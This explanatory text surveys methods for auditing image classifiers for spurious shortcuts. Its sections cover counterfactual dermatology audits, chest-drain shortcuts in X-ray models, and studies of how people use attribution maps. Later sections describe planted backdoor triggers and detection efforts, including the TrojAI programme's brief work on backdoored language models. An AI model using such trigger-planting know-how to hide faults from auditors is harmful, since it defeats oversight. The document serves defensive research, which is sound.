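A counterfactual image shows what would have to be different for a classifier to change its output. Investigators can sometimes make one with a pen. In a case DeGrave describes, they marked patients' skin with violet surgical ink and compared a skin cancer classifier's outputs before and after. The classifier, which had European approval, relied partly on the ink.

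Examiners need software to alter most features, because they can't draw something like an irregular pigment pattern onto a patient. The altered image has to look like a real photograph, and a doctor has to be able to see what changed. The software therefore can't search for any change that flips the label, since tiny changes to many pixels can flip it without a visible difference.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this approach in 2023 to audit five skin classifiers. A journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), followed that December. For each classifier, they trained generators, networks that take a photograph and a target score and return an altered photograph. The classifier itself stayed fixed. Training minimised a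 sum of three penalties:

loss = L_real + L_score + 3 × L_return

- L_real is high when a second network, the discriminator, can tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. The discriminator trains at the same time, so the generator has to keep improving.
- L_score is high when the classifier's output for the altered photograph is far from the target.
- L_return is high when the generator can't recover the original photograph. If the target is the score the photograph already has, the generator should change nothing. If it has altered a photograph to get another score, it should be able to change it back.

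The generator then made two versions of each photograph, one with a target of 0.05 ("benign") and one with a target of 0.95 ("malignant"). In one example, the smartphone app Scanoma scored the original 0.82, the "benign" version 0.08 and the "malignant" version 0.94.

The dermatologists compared the malignant and benign versions with each other, not with the original. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, a dermatologist comparing the malignant version with the original might conclude that the classifier associates blur with cancer. The benign version is just as blurred, so comparing the two versions avoids this mistake. It doesn't help with traces that the generator leaves only when it pushes the score in one direction.

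In an earlier version of the technique, the discriminator compared each generated picture with real photographs that had received a similar score. If malignant photographs often contained a ruler, training would have pushed the generator to add rulers even for a classifier that ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues removed this pressure by having the discriminator compare the generated pictures with real photographs of any score.

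### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

The task was to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Some photographs were dermoscopic, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The others, called clinical photographs, came from ordinary cameras.

| Classifier | Origin | Intended photographs |
|---|---|---|
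| DeepDerm | Copy of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the same data | Both kinds |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has European approval | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Clinical |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Clinical |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller rebuild of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

The five classifiers' AUCs varied widely and were often low, with at least one below 0.5. The rebuilt competition winner had an AUC of 0.966 in cross-validation on its own type of data. But none of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, the only test set known to be new to all of them. That set was probably harder than average because it consisted of lesions that doctors had thought worth a biopsy and included more dark skin and rare conditions.

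The audit used 192 photographs. Each was included only if the generators produced versions of it that fell on the correct sides of all five classifiers' thresholds and both dermatologists found those versions free of obvious defects. One pair per photograph for each classifier made 960 pairs. The software shuffled the pairs and put the malignant version on a random side, so the dermatologists didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version was which. For each pair, they first chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and then recorded every difference they noticed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers turned those descriptions into a list of options for the rest. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

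The researchers counted how often each feature differed and in which direction. They assigned a feature a direction only if the dermatologists saw it at least twice as often in one version as in the other.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards "malignant", except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards "malignant" | Sound |
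| Irregular pigment network | Towards "malignant" in three classifiers | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards "malignant", most clearly in SIIM-ISIC | Sound |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Debatable |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards "benign" in dermoscopic images, sometimes "malignant" in clinical ones | Probably irrelevant |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
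| Darker surrounding skin | Towards "malignant" in clinical images | Unclear |

Darkness of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. ModelDerm treated darkness as a sign of a harmless lesion in dermoscopic photographs, a type missing from its training data. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might link hair to melanoma because its training set happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. In the dermoscopic images, the classifiers mostly linked hair to harmless lesions, which a similar coincidence in the training data could also explain.

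The researchers could change colour without altering other features, so they used it to check the method by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs. DeepDerm scored pinker photographs as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. The largest average change from any colour shift was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the diagnosis of the same mole.

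This is stronger evidence than the annotations alone, because simple arithmetic changed the colours, without a generator. But it confirms only one of the doubtful features. The audit also didn't measure how many wrong diagnoses the doubtful features cause, so nobody knows how much they contributed to the poor performance at Stanford.

Some errors were reasonable. For example, Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it themselves. Scanoma's rankings of which picture in each pair looked more like melanoma also matched the dermatologists' most closely, although other classifiers were more accurate.

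### What the pairs reveal and what the generator hides

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. It could mark the mole in the same way whether the classifier relied on the mole's darkness, number of colours or pigment network. Su-In Lee, who helped lead both audits, makes a similar point in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024). The team made maps with three methods, but it presents its view that maps would have missed most of these features as a surmise, not a finding from a measured comparison.

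A weakness of the pairs is that several features can change at once. If the malignant version is darker, has more colours and shows less hair, an auditor can't tell from the pair whether any one of these changes would have been enough to change the classifier's output, or whether two features matter only in combination. Counting over hundreds of pairs shows which features tend to change, but a feature may be counted often because the classifier is sensitive to it, because many photographs contain it, or because dermatologists notice it easily.

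Skin tone is the most worrying case. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, especially for SIIM-ISIC. The classifier may give higher malignancy scores to people with dark skin, or it may react to shadows and underexposed photographs. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by changing the brightness directly, but the results depended on how they changed it.

The generator also limits what the dermatologists can see. Generators of this type are good at changing colours and textures but probably poor at changing shapes. A classifier could rely heavily on the size of a lesion, and size could still rarely appear as a difference because darkening the lesion was an easier way to reach the target. Features that are rare in the photographs, such as stitches, may not appear at all. The researchers chose the weight of 3 for L_return by eye, starting at 100 and lowering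 it until the differences were visible.

A feature that appears consistently in the pairs is worth testing directly, but its absence is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. When the researchers retrained a generator from scratch, the same features differed between its benign and malignant versions. These differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in training, though every generator of this design could still miss the same features.

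### Detecting the treatment instead of the disease

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray. Many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in a hospital's archive therefore show patients who have already been diagnosed. A classifier can score well on these images by detecting the drain, but it will then be least useful for the patients who need it most, those with an undiagnosed collapsed lung.

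*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) summarises the earlier evidence on chest drains. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner, a critic who preferred thorough validation to explanations, and her colleagues found that a classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Other researchers later found the same pattern in a second large image collection and in six newer models trained on images together with text. These studies compared performance between subgroups rather than inspecting the network, which was possible because doctors know about drains and someone had labelled them.

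Those labels are a weak point. The big public collections don't record drains, so researchers commonly train one classifier to find drains and use it to test another. The drain classifier in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers kept only its most confident answers. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) was 97.1 percent accurate, but Pedersen and colleagues note that the label set it learned from covers only patients with a collapsed lung. They used labels from a similar detector and found drains in three images that it had labelled drain-free.

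One audit examined MedCLIP, a published model for chest X-rays and medical text. The auditors trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations at 17 points in the model's image network. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than the one found in 2020.

How much such a gap means depends on which patients without a collapsed lung are in each comparison. If both comparisons use the same ones, a classifier that detects only drains does far better on the images with drains. If each group has its own, as the counts in this audit suggest, that classifier gets 0.5 in both groups, because either all the patients in a group have drains or none do. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores drains. A more revealing test would compare X-rays with a collapsed lung but no drain to X-rays with a drain but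 no collapsed lung, since a classifier that relied on drains would do badly there.

According to labels produced by another classifier, drains appear in 63 percent of the test images with a collapsed lung and 46 percent of the others. If those labels are right, a classifier that detected only drains would have an overall AUC of about 0.59, far below the probe's 0.839, so drains can't explain most of the probe's performance. But if none of the patients without a collapsed lung had drains, that AUC would be about 0.82, so the conclusion depends heavily on the accuracy of the labels.

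### Letting a language model sort the features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could find the drain shortcut without anyone naming it. They selected 1,152 training X-rays from the public collection CheXpert, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. They then trained a simple linear classifier on top of RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray network whose weights they left unchanged. The test set had 25 patients in each of four groups, covering every combination of collapsed lung and drain, present or absent. In the worst group, the classifier was 33.3 percent accurate, compared with 56.0 percent for one trained on balanced data.

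To look for the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the network's activations. They kept the 120 features that best separated the training images with a collapsed lung from those without. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then scored each feature from 0 to 10 on how clearly it was a spurious cue, based on the five X-rays that activated the feature most, with the active regions highlighted.

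The researchers wrote two sets of instructions. The first explained the drain problem and asked about tubes, and the model gave 24 features a score of at least 8. The second described spurious cues in general terms, mentioning medical devices and image borders but not drains. With these instructions, 38 features scored at least 8, including 18 of the previous 24. The 20 new features responded to cues such as heart-monitor leads, text on the X-ray and the edge of the picture.

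The researchers then used the selected features to identify directions in the activation space to suppress, and retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on them. In several versions, accuracy in the worst group matched or exceeded the 56.0 percent from balanced training. The concept direction for drains, which they had calculated separately using drain labels, lay almost entirely within the suppressed directions.

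This is good evidence that a general description of the problem can be enough to find an obvious shortcut. But the researchers had made the shortcut as strong as possible, whereas in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, 75 percent of the training images with a collapsed lung showed a drain. The procedure also relied partly on drain labels, because the researchers calculated the directions from 600 X-rays balanced by drain status. With 25 patients per group, 56 percent means about 14 correct answers, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 73 percent, and even the repaired classifier would be far from ready for use in a hospital.

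The team judged the language model's choices by how well the repair worked and did not have a radiologist review each feature, so it is unclear how many of the 38 features a radiologist would reject. SemanticLens's melanoma result similarly depended on which concepts the researchers listed as valid. Researchers are also applying these tools to other scans. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for a classifier trained to detect suspicious calcium deposits in mammograms.

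### Deciding which reasons are wrong

Many diagnoses have written criteria, so auditors can check a classifier's features against these instead of relying on their own intuition. But a feature can be useful without being in the guidelines. Brown spots around a mole may be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, yet no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma lists them. DeGrave cites a later study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles, so training a classifier to ignore the spots might discard real evidence. Still, some of the five classifiers treated the spots as a sign of cancer and others as a sign of a harmless mole, so at least some were probably using the feature wrongly.

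A feature can also be predictive but unwanted. If an X-ray classifier raises its COVID-19 score for men, the doctor who reads the score may count the patient's sex twice, because the doctor already knows it. Whether this is a fault depends on how the hospital combines the score with other information, and nobody can determine that by inspecting the network.

Experts can describe only the features they can see. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, for example, which eye doctors find very difficult. If a skin classifier relied on a feature that is similarly hard to see, the dermatologists might have seen no difference between the two versions, or might have noted another change that happened to come with it.

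### Getting hold of the classifier

DeGrave and colleagues needed each classifier's weights to train their generators, because the generator learns from gradients that pass through the classifier. Several developers of prominent skin classifiers declined to share theirs. ModelDerm's developers wouldn't release the latest version because they planned to commercialise it, so the audit covers the 2018 version. For the two smartphone apps, the researchers extracted the networks from the Android files, rebuilt them in their own software and checked on 1,000 images that the outputs closely matched. The competition winner required 720 network runs per photograph, which made it too large to audit, so they trained a smaller classifier in the same way.

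These workarounds produced useful audits, but the audited model was not always the product that patients use. D'Amour and colleagues found that even training with a different random seed can change how a classifier behaves on unfamiliar images. If an audit finds a shortcut in an older version or a rebuilt copy, that is a reason to test the current product for it. Finding no shortcut in the copy is only weak evidence that the product is free of them.

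## Experiments with planted faults

An audit that finds no shortcut can't show whether the classifier has none or the method missed one. To measure how well an inspection method works, researchers therefore plant a fault and check whether the method finds it.

With 20 faulty classifiers and 20 sound ones, researchers can count how many faults an interpretability method catches and how many false alarms it raises. They need the sound ones because a method that called every classifier faulty would catch all 20 faults. Scrambling a network's weights, the test described earlier, can expose a method whose maps don't depend on those weights, but it can't show that a map marks the right part of the image.

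Researchers cannot easily be sure that a classifier uses the feature they planted. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and others trained a classifier to tell dogs from birds in photographs where the background always matched the animal. They reasoned that a correct map should mark only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the same photographs could also do well from the animal alone, so a map that marked the animal might have been correct.

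### A tag, a stripe pattern and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. The researchers wanted to find out whether existing methods would reveal the problem.

The experiments used classifiers trained for three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. Each faulty classifier was trained on data in which one label was linked to a spurious feature, which was a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is hard to notice.

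To confirm that a classifier relied on the feature, the researchers took images that lacked it and that the classifier did not give the linked label. They added the feature and calculated:

spurious score = images that switch to the linked label / images tested

If 90 out of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a classifier as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for all three features and every label. These cut-offs separate faulty classifiers clearly from sound ones, but they exclude classifiers that rely only partly on a tag. The COVID-19 classifiers, for example, combined the lettering on an X-ray with other cues.

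Adebayo and colleagues then measured three things:

- **Detecting a known fault.** They compared the faulty classifier's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A close match is good.
- **Cause for concern.** They compared the faulty and sound classifiers' maps of images without the tag. A close match is bad, because an engineer who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
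- **False alarms.** They compared the two classifiers' maps of tagged images. A close match is bad here too, because the sound classifier would also look faulty.

They scored the similarity of two maps on a scale where 1 means identical. As a rule of thumb, they called scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled the ideal map. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image.

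| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An engineer who suspected the tag would probably see it marked on the map of a tagged X-ray. But the sound classifiers' maps also resembled the ideal map, and for dogs there was almost no difference between sound and faulty classifiers. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both, as expected of a method that mostly traces edges. The similarity score probably also rises when blank areas match, so some of the agreement may only mean that both maps were mostly empty.

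*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already found that some attribution methods were more likely than others to exaggerate a feature's importance, which raises the same concern about false alarms.

For hand X-rays without the tag, the faulty and sound classifiers' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. Maps with a similarity of 0.35 look quite different, but the engineer can't use this difference as a warning because they have only one classifier and don't know what a sound one's map would look like. Two sound classifiers trained with different random seeds would also produce somewhat different maps. The maps also can't mark the tag, because it isn't in these X-rays.

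The maps did much worse on the blur. Even for blurred hand X-rays, their similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21. Another table in the paper's appendix, which seems to use the same measure under a different name, gives 0.49 to 0.92, so the blur result is less certain than the tag result.

The researchers also tried TCAV, which tests whether a classifier is sensitive to a concept the examiner chooses. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them directly. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results for faulty and sound classifiers did not differ significantly. TCAV missed the blur even when they tested for it, but it was less prone to false alarms than the maps.

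A third kind of method ranks the training images by how much each one influenced the classifier's error on a given test image. When the test image had the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the classifier was faulty. An engineer would still have to pick such a test image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. With a faulty classifier, more of the top-ranked images also shared the test image's correct label. People usually take that as a good sign, so the ranking could make a faulty classifier look more trustworthy.

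Software that proposes its own concepts may not remove the need to guess them. Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of one such method, which cuts images into segments. This step isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

In these experiments, the methods could often confirm a visible fault that somebody already suspected, but they mostly failed if nobody suspected the fault or people couldn't see it. This limits their value, because someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a tag can test that more directly by adding the tag to some images and counting how many labels change. The researchers used this same test to confirm the fault.

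*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a less pessimistic conclusion, stating in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was ready for use. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, the most influential training images or, as a control, only the classifier's answers. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

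| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only group that clearly rejected the faulty classifiers had been warned and saw TCAV results. A warning didn't help people who saw SmoothGrad maps, although these maps can mark a visible tag.

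The unprompted ratings show a hint of an effect. People who saw maps or TCAV results gave faulty classifiers a median rating of 3 and sound ones a 4, while people who saw only the answers gave both a 4. The researchers did not find this conclusive, and a median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure. Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field, so a professional auditor might do better. In practice, a rating of 3 would be a poor safeguard because it leaves the decision open.

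### Finding a watermark and noticing its absence

Zhou and colleagues randomly gave each photograph in a set of bird pictures one of two labels, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. They then altered part of every photograph that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness. A classifier that did well on new photographs had to be using the alteration. Of the 100 classifiers they trained, 70 were more than 95 percent accurate.

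For these classifiers, a correct map should put nearly all of its attribution inside the altered area. SHAP came closest of the five methods, putting an average of 69 percent there. But the altered areas covered about 40 percent of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about the same percentage. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* reports that most of the methods barely reached a random baseline and that some did worse in certain cases.

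This is a strict way to score a map. A map could spread 60 percent of its attribution thinly over the bird and still have its brightest spot on the watermark, where an examiner would probably notice it. The low scores therefore don't mean the maps would always have misled people.

The methods were often better at highlighting a watermark than at showing that its absence had determined the classifier's answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the classifier checks for the watermark and defaults to the other label if it finds none. Methods such as LIME can hide a watermark in a picture but can't easily add one.

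This would be a serious problem with the classifier that detected rulers instead of skin cancer. If it missed a cancer in a clinic without rulers, a doctor who checked the map for that image would see no ruler marked, and might assume the classifier had highlighted patches of skin for medical reasons.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were. SHAP marked watermarks better when they were more visible, but examiners most need help with faint ones. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. Serena Booth, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a network may use something people can't perceive at all, such as an image's resolution.

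One recommendation is to do a dry run before a real inspection. Developers train a classifier that has to use a known feature, then check that the chosen interpretability method marks it. A method that fails is a poor choice for that kind of feature, but passing with a watermark is little evidence that the method would also find a blur.

### Comparing a suspect with sound classifiers

An engineer with a dozen sound classifiers could at least check whether a suspect's maps are unusual. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this with 12 normal copies of a ResNet-50, trained with different random seeds, and 24 abnormal ones. They calculated:

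anomaly score = average difference between the suspect's maps and the normal maps / average difference among the normal maps

If the suspect classifier's maps differ from the normal ones by 0.6 on average, and the normal ones differ from each other by 0.5, the score is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ImageNet test photographs and counted a classifier as detected if it scored higher than all 12 normal copies.

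The methods caught nearly all the classifiers with drastic abnormalities, such as those trained on very noisy images. But most of these classifiers were also noticeably less accurate, so an ordinary test would have exposed them. Results were much less consistent for abnormalities that usually left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The table shows how many classifiers each method detected. Caricatures are synthesised images that exaggerate what a layer responds to in a photograph.

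| Abnormality | Classifiers | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden reaction to a planted pattern | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients detected all four classifiers trained with printed class numbers, which is more encouraging than the results of Adebayo and colleagues. But the method that did best on printed numbers did worst on hidden patterns, so an examiner would have to use several methods. A high score also shows only that the classifier is unusual in some way, without identifying the spurious feature.

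The larger difficulty is getting sound classifiers for comparison. If many images in a clinic's archive contain rulers, every copy of the classifier trained on them will probably learn to use the rulers. The copies will all have similar maps, so none will stand out.

### Twelve planted faults and an edge detector

Security researchers call a hidden fault of this kind a trojan or backdoor, and the feature that sets it off a trigger. Casper and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier with 12 such faults to test inspection methods. Each trigger led to an unrelated label:

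- Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley, for example, produced the label "bullfrog".
- Four were styles that changed the whole photograph, such as the texture of elephant skin, which produced "ice cream".
- Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced "cicada".

The pasted pictures and styles produced the planted label in 82 to 100 percent of cases, while the objects did so in 31 to 43 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a developer who tested only on such photographs would have little reason to suspect the 12 faults.

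Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using photographs that contained one of the pasted triggers. They measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using the classifier.

Covering parts of the photograph in turn, as Zeiler and Fergus had done with their grey square, was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including LIME and the plain gradient, beat it modestly on average. A map that is no better than an edge detector is no more useful to the examiner than the photograph itself. Casper and colleagues warn that covering parts one at a time still has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

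In a later version of their paper, Denain and Steinhardt interpret these results more favourably, pointing out that most of the methods could roughly locate the trigger even though they failed to beat the simple baseline. A pasted picture also has its own outlines, which may have made the edge detector unusually hard to beat. But the examiner already had a photograph with the trigger in it, which an engineer looking for an unsuspected fault would lack.

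### Images that reveal the trigger

Some methods don't need a photograph containing the trigger. The examiner chooses a label, such as "cicada", and software synthesises a patch that makes the classifier give that label to photographs containing the patch. If the classifier associates forks with cicadas, the patch may look like a fork. Some methods use an image generator to make the patches. Another searches a large collection of natural images for those that affect the network's activations in a similar way to synthesised patches.

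Casper and colleagues tested nine of these methods on 1,000 people. For each of the 12 faults, participants saw images from one method, or from all nine, and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, participants chose correctly 49 percent of the time, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from guessing (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*).

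Images of what individual units respond to were less helpful than images synthesised for the label itself. The researchers think this is because several units together usually represent a trigger, and many of the units they visualised were barely related to it.

The 49 percent is well above chance, but the test was easier than a real audit. The researchers had already chosen the affected label, and the correct answer was always among the eight options. An auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have to examine 1,000 labels and interpret the images without a list of possible answers.

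The 2024 competition invited other teams to do better on the same classifier. One team, Yun and colleagues, set a new record with an improved version of a method that uses an image generator. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give the scores for each fault for FEUD, the entry with the second-highest average:

| Type of trigger | People who identified it | Average |
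|---|---|---|
| Pasted picture | Smiley 82%, clownfish 92%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Style | Jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, jelly beans 27%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
| Object | Fork 85%, apple 3%, sandwich 88%, doughnut 76% | 63% |

The average over all 12 faults is about 45 percent, slightly below the earlier best result, so the record doesn't reflect a general improvement. Results also varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. People nearly always recognised the clownfish but scored exactly at chance for styles. They scored below chance for the apple, so the synthesised images apparently led them towards a wrong answer.

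The teams knew these 12 triggers in advance and could have adjusted their methods to reveal them. The competition therefore included four more faults with secret triggers, all ordinary objects. Two of the five entries identified all four objects, two identified three, and one identified one. The teams had no list of options, so this is stronger evidence than the multiple-choice scores, but they were experts and could use any method.

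One of the two fully successful entries, TextCAVs by Angus Nicolson, tests a classifier's sensitivity to concepts described in words. To find the planted faults automatically, it searches for concepts that affect the classifier being tested more than they affect an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Yun and colleagues also used differences between the two classifiers. This comparison works well for planted faults, which only the tested classifier has, but it would probably miss the link between bird feeders and hummingbirds, because four different ImageNet classifiers had learned it.

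### Looking for faults in the weights

The report by Reese and colleagues is the final report on TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency announced in 2019. Teams in the programme received collections of models, some with planted faults, and wrote software to estimate whether each model was faulty. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds added language models and other systems.

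The teams settled on two main approaches. One looks for statistical irregularities in a network's weights without running any images through it. This is fast, and it worked best on smaller networks when the teams had reference networks for comparison. It worked much less well on large networks, where the traces of a fault become too faint to stand out. The other approach works backwards from the model's outputs to reconstruct the trigger, much like the methods that synthesise images. It takes more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful, especially on larger models.

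Many detectors overfit the models in their training set and did worse on others. They were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, but the improvement did not always carry over to models held back for final testing.

Even a reliable detector based on weights could only flag a skin classifier as faulty. Someone would still have to find out that the cause was a ruler in the images. A small company with one skin classifier is also unlikely to have the large collection of similar networks, some sound and some faulty, needed to train a detector.

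TrojAI's work on language models also illustrates the difference between known and unknown faults. Linear classifiers could usually detect from a model's activations whether a planted fault was active, but researchers had to train them on labelled examples of that fault. Researchers had trouble isolating a feature for the fault with sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. The experiments used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable.

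### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A classifier with a planted trigger usually reacts to it very strongly, and Casper and colleagues note that this may make planted faults much easier to find than real ones. If so, a method that misses a planted smiley that triggers its label 96 percent of the time is unlikely to find a shortcut that only sometimes changes the answer. Strength isn't the only thing that matters, though, because FEUD's users recognised the objects at least as often as the pasted pictures, even though the objects triggered the planted label less than half as often.

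Planted faults also make less sense than natural ones, so they are easier to recognise but harder to predict. An examiner who sees forks in images synthesised for "cicada" knows that something is wrong, because forks have nothing to do with cicadas. The same examiner might accept a bird feeder in images synthesised for "hummingbird" as part of the scene. However, someone who knows how people photograph hummingbirds could guess in advance that feeders might be a problem, while nobody would guess forks.

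TrojAI provided some evidence that planted faults and faults that models learn by themselves have a lot in common. Its detectors raised false alarms about models without planted faults, partly because those models had learned shortcuts. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. Such an alarm is a mistake if the aim is to catch sabotage, but it could be useful to a developer checking a classifier before release.

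Casper and colleagues also used one of the methods they had tested on planted faults to find natural ones. They found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could change an ordinary ImageNet classifier's label to "carton". They also used the method to find working patches for all nine earlier examples of such errors that they knew of, including those from the activation atlas. Nobody knows how many natural faults the method missed.

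Researchers have since built tests with a wider range of faults. Li and colleagues tested their AI agent, SAIA, on 130 artificial classifiers with 18 types of reliance, including reliance on an object's colour, material or surroundings. Some classifiers are deliberately unusual, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. These cases help show whether the agent learns from its experiments or only guesses common stereotypes. A separate program adds the reliance to each classifier's output, so this benchmark can't show whether a method would find a shortcut in a network's weights.

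The 2026 experiment with chest drains is closer to the engineer's problem, because the classifier had learned the shortcut from X-rays and Claude needed only a general description of spurious cues. But people can see and name a drain, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same procedure would flag a slightly blurred background.

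## Experiments with people who use explanations

A person can look at an attribution map that correctly marks the patch of snow a classifier relies on and still misunderstand the classifier. To find out whether explanations improve people's judgement, researchers have to compare people who see them with people who don't, and many studies lack the second group.

It also matters which judgement an experiment measures. Most experiments ask people about single labels, whereas an auditor has to judge the whole classifier. Suppose the farmer's snow detector correctly labels a wolf in snow, and a map marks only the snow. The map may mislead someone into rejecting the correct label, but it also shows an auditor why the classifier should not be installed.

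### Twenty-seven students and a snow detector

The husky and wolf experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* tested people's judgement of a whole classifier. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, including a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". They then said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next, they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

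| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no control group. Every student looked at the photographs twice, and a second look might have helped some of them even without an explanation. The deliberately bad classifier relied on a feature that anyone can see and name, and 17 students distrusted it from the start. The students saw no explanations of a sound wolf classifier, so we can't tell whether trust would have dropped for that one too.

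*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later husky and wolf test in which a control group saw a map unrelated to the classifier, in case people try harder when they get any explanation. The groups with real attribution maps did better.

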